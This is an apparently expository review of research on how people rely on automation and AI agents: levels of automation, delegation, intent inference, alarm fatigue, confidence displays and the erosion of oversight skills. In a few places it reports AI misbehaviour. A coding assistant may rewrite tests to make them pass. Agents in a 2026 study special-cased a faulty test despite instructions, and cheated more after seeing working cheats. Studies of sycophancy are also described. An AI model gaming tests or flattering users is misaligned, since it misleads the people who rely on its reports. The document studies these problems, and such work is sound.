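Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in 1999 that improving the display and leaving the pilot in charge did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between the person and the computer. The display they tested followed a suggestion from Inagaki's analysis to show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". The "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure.

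The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. They compared a computer that waited for consent (level 5), one that acted unless the operator vetoed it (level 6), and one that acted and then reported (level 7). Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 gave the lowest workload. The operators were simulated, so these results depend on assumptions about how people behave.

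### Experiments that compare the two

Few experiments have directly compared adaptive with adaptable automation. In one that Johnson discusses, Sauer and colleagues (2012) trained 36 people for three hours to run a simulated, highly automated industrial process, then tested them for four hours in both quiet and noisy conditions. One group changed the level of automation themselves. The system changed it for the other two groups, in response to particular events for one and to the person's performance for the other.

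No group clearly performed best, though with perhaps a dozen people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who controlled the level themselves managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. The group whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. The system also set the level for the group with the event-based trigger, which suggests that the stress came from the performance trigger and not from system control in general. Johnson cites this experiment, together with work by Sauer and Wastell (2013), as evidence that people can find performance triggers stressful.

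Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found more support for system control. Their participants monitored gauges, managed resources and kept a target centred. In one experiment, a system switched the tracking task between manual and automatic based on the electrical activity of each person's brain. In another, people switched it themselves. Those with the brain-based system were more aware of the gauge readings and had a lower workload. Those who controlled the switching did worse on resource management.

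Bailey and colleagues tested the two systems in separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result. But the result fits Rouse's argument. People who were already doing three tasks at once had the added task of deciding when to switch.

In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot arm. In the adaptive group, the robot moved at full speed when the person was more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer, and stopped at 25 centimetres. People in the adaptable group could use buttons to choose 30%, 65% or 100% of full speed. In the third group, the speed stayed at 65%.

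The adaptive group reported the most flow, the feeling of being absorbed in the work. Their average was 8.5 out of 11, compared with 6.9 in the adaptable group and 4.7 with a fixed speed. The adaptable group felt they had more autonomy but found the work more demanding. The adaptive group had the fastest production times, but this is weak evidence about who should have authority because the robots ran at different speeds. The adaptive robot ran at full speed whenever the person stood back, while the adaptable robot started at 65% and people changed its speed only about once on average. The adaptive group also had only six members. Berretta and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement was consistently better.

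None of these experiments supports a general rule. System control looks better when people are too busy to choose, and user control looks better when they have time and want to stay involved. The quality of the trigger matters at least as much, because a user who takes ten seconds to press a button may do better than a system that takes three minutes to detect the problem.

### Delegation: stating a goal and its limits

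Choosing a level of automation is a crude way to tell a system what the user wants. A person supervising a team usually describes the job, sets some limits, and leaves the rest to the team, rather than naming a level of autonomy.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) proposed that people direct automation in the same way. Their system, Playbook, is named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. An operator calls a "play", such as searching an area with drones, and can add as many instructions as they like, such as which drone to send or which valley to avoid. The software plans the remaining steps within those limits. Because it decides whatever the operator leaves out, a single request can involve much automation in one part and very little in another.

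In early experiments, people used a simple version of Playbook to direct teams of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the results as preliminary evidence that delegation can improve a system's performance. They add that nobody yet knew whether the benefit would hold under high workload and stress. Describing a job takes effort, which prepared plays reduce only if one of them suits the situation.

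Delegation can also fail because the instruction does not express what the person wants. A coding assistant told to make all the tests pass can obey by rewriting the tests. The person could have told it to leave the tests alone, but only if they had foreseen that it might change them.

A slip can also make the user's instruction differ from their intent. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992 (Inagaki gives the year as 1991). Its pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 150 knots, this was nearly four times the intended rate of about 880 feet per minute. The pilots could have noticed clues on the displays, but an autopilot that repeated the instruction in both units might have exposed the mistake before the descent began.

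The user's intention can change while an earlier instruction stays in force. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally commanded a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The pilot then decided to land anyway and pushed the nose down without correctly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated this as a disturbance and pitched the nose up to correct it. The pilot pushed harder, the autopilot corrected further, and the aircraft crashed.

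### Intent inference: working out the goal from actions

At Nagoya, the pilot's actions were better evidence of what the pilot wanted than the command was. Intent inference works out a person's plan from their actions, so the person doesn't have to state it. The idea grew out of a 1970s project at the University of Illinois, where Rouse and others found that a pilot and a computer could choose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted.

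Inagaki summarises a method that Rouse, Norman Geddes and Renwick Curry described in 1987–88:

1. The software compares the person's actions with stored scripts, which are the sequences of actions it expects.
2. If a script matches, the software treats the actions as explained.
3. If none matches, it looks for a plan that would explain the actions and serve one of the person's known goals. If it finds one, it activates the scripts for that plan.
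4. If it finds no such plan, it passes the actions to an error monitor.

A pilot who slows down and lowers the flaps is probably preparing to land, so software that infers the pilot's intent could display the landing checklist. If the pilot has slowed down for a reason the designers never listed, the software may treat a deliberate action as an error. It may also infer the wrong plan when two plans begin with the same actions, and the pilot may not know which plan it has inferred.

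The Pilot's Associate, a programme of the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA, tried to build a cockpit assistant that combined such knowledge of the pilot with assessments of the aircraft and its surroundings. The assistant was meant to respond to immediate threats, work out how they affected the mission, and give the pilot information when the pilot wanted it. The programme revealed many gaps in the technology. Rouse concluded that designers of such aids need to thoroughly understand everything else that goes on in the cockpit.

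Joel Greenstein and Mark Revesman compared having people tell the computer their plans with having the computer predict them. Telling the computer led to a more precise understanding and better situation awareness, but could increase workload. Prediction spares people that work, but Inagaki warns that it can cause new surprises if the model doesn't fit the person or the person's behaviour changes over time.

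Inferring the user's intent is safest when every plausible intention calls for the same action. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb away from a mountain at maximum thrust but left the speed brakes extended from their descent. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting the brakes extended during such a climb, so Inagaki suggests the aircraft could reasonably have retracted them itself, and believes this could have prevented the crash.

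Instructions to an AI agent are often ambiguous. An engineer who asks an agent to "clean up" the payment code might want clearer names or might want old functions deleted. The agent could guess from the engineer's recent edits, but deleting functions on a wrong guess could stop payments, so it makes sense for the agent to change the names and ask before deleting anything. An agent that knows what a user wants must still decide whether to help, since some users have harmful aims.

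### Relying less in order to learn

The user's goal affects how much reliance is appropriate, even when the system and the task stay the same. An accountant who needs this month's figures and a trainee who needs to learn how to produce them might use the same accurate program. The accountant should probably let it do the work. The trainee would also get the right figures that way, but might learn very little.

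The usual measures of reliance do not account for the user's intent. If the trainee sees the program's correct answer, sticks with a wrong one and then finds the mistake alone, the case counts as a failure under relative AI reliance, even though finding the mistake might be very useful to someone trying to learn.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes, and then took an exam without AI.

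| Compared with students who had no AI | Score during practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

A student who wanted a finished worksheet was right to use the chatbot, but one who wanted to pass the exam would have done better without it. The tutoring version avoided this harm. It greatly raised practice scores but produced no clear gain on the exam, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference between the two versions came from giving hints.

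*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among programmers. The study asked 52 people, mostly junior developers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

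Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write most of the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or made sure they understood the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may partly reflect greater curiosity or ability. Still, the results suggest that someone who wants to learn could rely on an assistant heavily for explanations and much less for finished work.

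Learning is a good reason to rely less on a system if the person will later have to work without it or judge its output. For example, an engineer might spend an hour each month making a change to the payment system that would take ten minutes with an agent. This practice takes ten extra hours a year, which costs $1,000 if the engineer's time is worth $100 an hour. If the practice would shorten a failure of the payment system by one hour, and each hour of failure costs the company $20,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of such a failure is above 5% a year.

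Keeping a skill may take less practice than acquiring it. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead. When they returned one to two years later, they did worse during the first fifteen minutes than at the end of their training. Other research suggests that people forget procedures more easily than this kind of continuous control, so an engineer may need to rehearse the steps for restoring a database more often than a pilot must practise holding a course.

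De Winter and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence that automation itself erodes skill. Showing this would require some people to work by hand for a long time while others used the automation, which few employers would accept. The experiments on learning with AI were much shorter, and they tested people acquiring a skill, so they don't show how quickly an expert would lose one.

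### What developers want to keep

Asking people how much autonomy they would give an AI system shows how they weigh some of these goals. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked professional developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The answers of 448 developers yielded 1,535 responses about particular tasks.

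They sorted each response by the most autonomy the developer would accept, using a five-level scale, not the ten-level one. At level 1, AI has no part in the task. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it produces the work but a developer must approve it. At level 4, AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it works with minimal human involvement. Three language models did the sorting by majority vote, and their results closely matched those of two researchers who checked a sample.

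The median response was level 3, and 26% of responses went higher. Developers accepted the most autonomy for testing, code review and security work. They accepted less for design and planning, and least for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. Some wanted to keep AI out of mentoring. But one developer found it "transformative" to ask AI questions that would have been embarrassing to ask a colleague, which is another case of relying on a system for explanations without handing over the task.

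Choudhuri and colleagues then tested how these limits related to developers' feelings about each task:

- Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI decide without their approval. The odds were 1.20 times as high for each standard deviation of demand.
- Developers who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI decide (odds ratio 0.78) and accepted less autonomy overall.
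- Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all (odds ratio 0.82). Accountability had no clear effect on whether they would let AI decide, or on the overall level they accepted.

These effects are modest. If 26% of developers would let AI decide on a typical task, odds 1.20 times as high would raise that to about 30%. The three odds ratios come from eight tests, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.03, so one of them could easily be due to chance. The survey cannot show that demand or accountability caused the differences. It also left out 412 people who wrote too little to classify, and they may have had weaker views about AI.

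More importantly, the survey measured what developers wanted, which may differ from the reliance that a task warrants. On demanding tasks, AI often makes more mistakes and a tired developer is less likely to catch them. Handing over the decision could then be over-reliance, or it could be sensible, as it was for the overloaded claims officer, whose own accuracy had fallen below the system's. Knowing that the developer wants help isn't enough to tell which.

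Accountability is more closely connected to warranted reliance, because someone who must answer for an error has more to lose from it and so more reason to check. But the developer's loss and the company's loss may differ. A developer who would be blamed for a bad AI repair, but not for a slow manual one, has a reason to refuse the agent's help even when it would save the company money.

Whether someone identifies with a task is not evidence of how well AI would do it. One developer did not want AI to write all the code for a design because they enjoyed coding and solving problems. If enjoying the work is part of the developer's goal, keeping some of the coding is appropriate reliance from their point of view. An employer who wants the code finished by Friday might call the same choice under-reliance, even if the two agree on every fact about the system.

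## How people's reliance shifts in practice and what corrects it

The developers in the Microsoft survey described how they wanted to use AI over the next few years. In practice, people decide how much to rely on a system one task at a time, and they may end up relying on it much more or less than they would have chosen in advance.

### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. According to *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* by Pak, Rovira and colleagues, the main finding was that people often don't use automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation.

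Reliance can change while a person's opinion of the system stays the same. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, note that people in simulations turned to unreliable automation when a fault left them unable to manage the simulated plant by hand.

Well-calibrated trust in a system isn't enough if users misjudge their own accuracy. The overloaded claims officer in the earlier example gets half of the unusual claims right, while the system gets 58% right. An officer who knows the system's accuracy but still believes their own is 85% will keep those claims instead of passing them to the system, and will make more mistakes as a result.

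Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether trust and behaviour move together when a system's reliability changes. They analysed results from 80 people recruited online, who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw the automation's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the automation's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

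Trust ratings did not differ between the groups or change significantly over time. But when people disagreed with the automation, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other (p < 0.001), though neither was significant alone. Switching changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points per block, or 10 to 15 points in all, while the automation's accuracy changed by 50 points.

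Holland and colleagues conclude that people can rely on a system more or less without their trust changing. But participants may not have noticed any change in the automation. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so they give them up easily. Automation that is always right disagrees only with wrong answers, while automation that is right half the time also disagrees with many correct ones, which people are more likely to keep. Participants could therefore switch to the automation's answer more often when it is better, without having learned anything about it.

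### Missed failures and ignored alarms

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people the kinds of joystick and fuel tasks used in the early Navy experiments, while automation monitored the engine gauges. People missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They had little trouble catching failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, likewise conclude from later reviews that complacency gets worse when people are busy and the automation performs consistently.

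Complacency looks less like laziness when a person has three tasks and has to neglect something. It's reasonable to neglect the display that has been right for the past half hour, but they get no signal when it stops being reasonable.

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is relaxing when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed dangers mainly reduce reliance. A family whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast may ignore it at breakfast but still trust its silence enough to sleep soundly at night.

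A developer can treat an AI code reviewer the same way, dismissing most of its warnings as fussy but accepting unflagged code without reading it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how depending on an aid can lead to errors of commission, where people follow its incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems it did not flag. A more sensitive reviewer would miss fewer problems but would usually raise more false alarms, so the developer might ignore even more of its warnings.

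False alarms can far outnumber real ones. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said 83% were false. If so, about 760 a day were real. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid.

### Workload, risk and the kind of task

Drivers in simulators have mostly not handed more work to automation when they were busier. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people drove the same route six times. They could choose when to switch on cruise control that adjusted to the speed of the car ahead. On half of the drives, they also had to add pairs of two-digit numbers in their heads.

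Doing the sums made people feel that it was harder to drive safely, but had no detectable effect on how often or how long they used cruise control. Traffic did affect use, which fell from 52.5% of the time people were moving in the lightest traffic to 42.5% in the heaviest, where there were also roadworks.

Drivers may have been sensible to use cruise control less in heavy traffic. In this simulator, the brake pedal did nothing while cruise control was on, so drivers had to press a button before they could brake. Most real cars turn cruise control off when the driver brakes, so people might be more willing to use it in traffic.

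Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a model to each of 16 people in a simulated automated car. The model assumes that drivers use the automation if their trust is high enough, their perceived risk is low enough, or their workload is high enough, and that these thresholds are specific to each driver. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most drivers' choices, and workload mattered for only one driver. Jeevanandam and Jain point out that the drivers had no second task, so their workload may never have been high enough to matter.

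These experiments are too small to rule out a moderate effect of workload. They also measured whether people turned automation on, not whether they checked what it did. The earlier experiment that found over-reliance under high mental workload measured how people responded to advice they had already received. Workload may affect checking more than it affects the decision to use a system.

Higher stakes can make people intervene more in an automated system's work. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gave each of 30 people $50 and told them they would lose some of it if they scored poorly in a simulated air-defence task. Some could lose $10 and others $40. Each person defended one zone while an automated teammate defended another. Those who could lose $40 intervened more often in the teammate's zone.

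Shaw suggests that these participants may have relied on the teammate too little and created unnecessary work, because they did not score significantly higher. But Shaw also reports that they let fewer enemies through, and that more enemies got through the teammate's zone than through the participants' own, so at least some of the interventions may have been warranted.

Trust also varies with the kind of technology and who is using it. Pak and colleagues had students, military cadets and older adults read 16 short stories about everyday technology, then rate how much each story's character should trust it. Older adults gave transport technology an average of 6.3 out of 7 and health technology 3.8. Cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between kinds of technology.

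Only the students clearly trusted reliable technology more than unreliable technology (5.6 versus 3.5). The other two groups rated both almost the same. The reliable and unreliable stories involved different devices, and rating a story is not the same as relying on a device. Even so, experiments that test only students could overstate how readily other people adjust their trust to reliability.

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

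In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

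In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. The second experiment repeated the test with recorded AI answers and found 44% and 3%. The third also measured confidence, and offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The results were:

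| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

With money at stake, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 when there was no money at stake. They answered more accurately, but still did much worse than people without AI. People playing for money lost an average of about 1.3 cents per question without AI and 6.4 cents with it.

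Participants in the fourth experiment saw a reminder of the payments before every question. This led people with AI to decline 8% of questions, up from 2%, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive but no AI. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically. In both experiments, payment improved accuracy only for people with AI, probably because they ignored more of its advice.

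Participants might have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot have been, because the chatbot's advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions on which relying on the chatbot would fail. Someone who had found chatbots right about most things could reasonably have expected this one to be right too. Their average confidence of 76 out of 100 is harder to defend, because the questions were about obscure details that they had no way to check within the task.

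The experiments also cannot show whether AI advice does more good than harm, because Marcoccia and colleagues measured only how much people lose when the advice is wrong. The overall effect also depends on how often the advice is right and how much people gain when it is.

Suppose that with correct advice, people would answer 90% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, earning an average of 8 cents per question. That would be 9.3 cents more than people earned without AI, while wrong advice made them 5.1 cents worse off. People would then gain from having the AI if it was right more than about 35% of the time. If a wrong answer cost a dollar, the AI would have to be right much more often. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

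### When being busy justifies relying more

High workload can justify relying more on a system, because it makes the person's own work worse, but it also leaves them less able to catch the system's errors.

Urging busy people to be careful may not help, because checking may not be worthwhile for them. Under the rule for deciding when to check an answer, a fresh claims officer should check an unusual claim if an error would cost more than about $9.50. Suppose an overloaded officer finds only 25% of errors instead of 75%, and each check costs $9 instead of $3 because it delays other work. The threshold then rises to about $86, so the officer should check fewer claims even though more errors will get through.

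Conklin and colleagues face this problem in a proposed system for submarines, where the technician who operates the combat systems would also review cybersecurity alerts. The system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it manoeuvres. When the workload was high, AI would handle more of the low-value alerts. When the submarine's external connections made an attack more likely, more alerts would go to the technician.

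They acknowledge that this could train the technician to approve whatever the AI does, and propose two safeguards. The system would keep a record of every alert the AI handled so that someone could check it later. It would also send some alerts to the technician even when it didn't need to. The record seems especially useful because people can check it when they have time. But checking it later cannot undo harm that has already happened, and nobody has yet tested the system.

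### Displaying confidence and prompting people

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which compared self-reported with actual reliance, divides methods for reducing over-reliance into two groups. Some help people understand the system and how reliable it is, and others make people consider the evidence themselves.

The simplest way to help people understand a system's reliability is to display its confidence in each answer, so that they can rely on the strong answers and question the weak ones. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with pilots using an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports that, in this study, continually updated information about the aid's confidence improved trust calibration and the joint performance of the pilots and the aid.

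A confidence display takes up attention, and it is useful only if the stated confidence is accurate. People also need to know how good they themselves are at the task.

People can also ignore a display of the system's reliability. Okamura and Yamada had participants fly a simulated drone and inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could check a photograph themselves or leave the inspection to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. Participants knew that people were right about 75% of the time on average.

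Some participants also received prompts. In bad weather, the software prompted anyone who chose automatic inspection if they had also chosen it at either of the previous two checkpoints. There were four versions of the prompt, each tested on a different group:

| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
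| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without prompts, people hardly changed their behaviour when the weather turned bad, despite the storm sounds, the fog and the indicator. Of the prompts, only the written message led to significantly more manual inspection in bad weather than no prompt did, perhaps because it referred to the choice people had to make.

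The differences in accuracy were not significant, but this may be because the groups were small. People were right in about 86% of their manual inspections in bad weather, so raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should increase overall accuracy from 58% to 73%, which is close to what happened. The analysis also left out 78 of the 194 participants, who steered off course and ran out of time, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

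Prompts are hard to use outside the experiment because the software has to detect when the person would do better than the system. Okamura and Yamada could tell when this was the case because they controlled the weather and the drone's accuracy. A chatbot usually can't detect that its answer about a film is wrong. If a system can detect that it is performing badly, it could hand back the task instead of prompting, though a prompt lets the user overrule it when they know better. The experiment ended without the weather improving, so it doesn't show whether people would have gone back to the drone once they could rely on it again.

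### Explaining weaknesses and showing failures

Shaw tested whether telling people where a system is weak helps them know which answers to question. In the study, 161 students supervised four drones that identified targets. For some students, three drones were always right and the fourth was right 70% of the time. Without further information, these students trusted and checked all four about equally. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback after each response trusted the weak drone less than the others, but performed only slightly better.

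General warnings that a system makes mistakes probably do less to correct people's reliance, because they don't identify which answer needs checking. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software-engineering students who knew that AI could give them incorrect information and relied on it anyway.

Explaining individual answers can make overreliance worse. In the law-school test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026).

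Understanding may matter more to people who use a system every day. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers working with software that sets routes for trains. The researchers expected reliability to matter less than in laboratory studies, because the software already had to be highly reliable, and found that understanding was the strongest dimension of trust. The software doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict from experience when to intervene. They rarely turn it off completely, but often make brief corrections. This understanding takes a long time to acquire, and developers can make it out of date by changing the software.

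Another approach is to let people see the system fail during training, which may persuade them more than reading about a failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

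Training with failures takes time, and trainers can include only the failures they know about. If failures are much more common in training than in real use, people may learn to rely on the system too little. The training's effect may also fade after months in which the system works well, since constant reliability encourages complacency.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also give their own answer before they see the system's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can accept advice. Answering first gives them something to compare with the advice, and may keep the advice from shaping their initial answer.

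Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than showing people explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that wants satisfied users may be reluctant to adopt them.

Deciding first doesn't prevent all over-reliance. Everyone in Holland and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the recommendation, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones when the automation was unreliable. Letting people choose whether to see the advice may help even less. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, where people had to request the AI's answer, they declined to answer 2% of the questions when no money was at stake. In the fifth, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, they declined 1%.

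The method also takes time on every decision, including the many the system gets right. Writing a full solution before using a coding agent would defeat the purpose of using one. An engineer could instead spend two minutes writing down the likely cause of a fault and what a good repair must not change, then compare the agent's work with these notes.

### Do AI agents erode the abilities that oversight needs?

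Most of these corrections depend on people having the skill and attention to use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with AI agents, including overseeing them, weakens both.

Nobody can test everything an agent might do, so companies ask people to approve its actions while it works. The person who approves them is usually also the user, who wants the job finished. Requests can arrive so often that people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work that kept the person's skills and knowledge fresh, the person can also become less able to judge its actions. If developers then use those approvals to train the agent, they may reward plans that are easy to approve instead of plans that are good.

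The evidence is strongest for lapses of attention. Decades of experiments show that people monitor poorly when a system rarely needs them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's 2026 study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but developers may have taken similar ones when reviewing their colleagues' code.

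There is less evidence that experienced people lose skills. In the most relevant study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. This is worrying because doctors need to spot growths themselves to catch the AI's mistakes. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

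Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a chatbot to write essays. People would be expected to think less while a chatbot does some of their writing, so weaker connectivity during the task doesn't show that they have become worse at writing without help. The experiments on learning with AI are better evidence of lasting harm, though only for learners.

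The feedback loop is mostly a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it only "potential". They cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them more than other people would. This supports the claim that approval is a poor measure of quality, but it does not show that approvals from tired overseers have made any agent worse.

Most of this evidence concerns people who let AI do their work, not people who carefully review what the AI does, so the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" also attributes the loss of skill to the wrong activity. An engineer who reads each repair, works out why the fault occurred and tests the agent's explanation may keep much of the skill that an engineer who only clicks "approve" would lose.

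Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't make adaptation impossible. The trained crews in the nuclear-plant simulators did not clearly get worse at handling failures as automation increased.

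Better alignment has not yet made oversight unnecessary. Current laws and safety policies still require it, and no developer has shown that its agents can do without it. Further improvement could make the remaining oversight harder, because people rarely stay alert for errors they almost never see.

Their remedies include many of the corrections above, along with breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular work without AI, and keeping the person who approves an action separate from the person who benefits from it. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays.

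Suppose an engineer reviews 20 changes a day and the agent makes a serious mistake in one change in 200. The engineer would see a real mistake about once every ten working days. Planting errors in another 2% of the changes would add about two a week, which would give the engineer a reason to stay alert and the company a way to measure how many errors get caught. Eight planted errors a month per engineer are too few to judge one person reliably, but enough to track a large team's catch rate over time.

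Someone has to make planted errors realistic and remove any that the engineer misses before the code goes into use. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing the agent any better. But planted errors could test the central claim directly. A company could randomly assign some engineers to do part of their work without the agent and the rest to use it for everything. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the engineers who always use the agent should catch fewer planted errors over the months, and the others should show a smaller decline.

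## How an AI system's alignment varies with its use

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the same AI system can do what people intended in one use and something quite different in another. How often an agent goes wrong depends on the task, the user, how freely it can act, and which other agents it works with. Planting errors in an agent's work can show how many its reviewers catch, but not how often the agent makes them.

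### Misalignment and inability

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to alter or bypass the tests, or write code that treated particular test inputs specially. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Suppose three agents attempt one of these problems:

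| What the agent submits | Passes the visible tests? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program, with a note that one test looks wrong | No | None |
| A program that uses the wrong method | No | Capability |
| A program that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it expects | Yes | Alignment |

The agent that got around the faulty test was already a good enough programmer to do so, and more skill would not make it follow the instructions. A company that looked only at the test results would choose that agent's program over the correct one.

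Misalignment can also go unnoticed when a system is unable to act on it. Among agents working alone, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60 when Vaid showed them code that cheated successfully. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some agents had followed the rules only because they hadn't found a way to break them.

Studies of flattery face a similar problem, because a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore uses only questions that a model answers correctly even when the answer options are swapped. If the model then changes its answer after a user states a wrong opinion, a lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

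### The subject of a conversation

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or praise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured it in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). Another Claude model assessed whether Claude spoke frankly, kept its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit.

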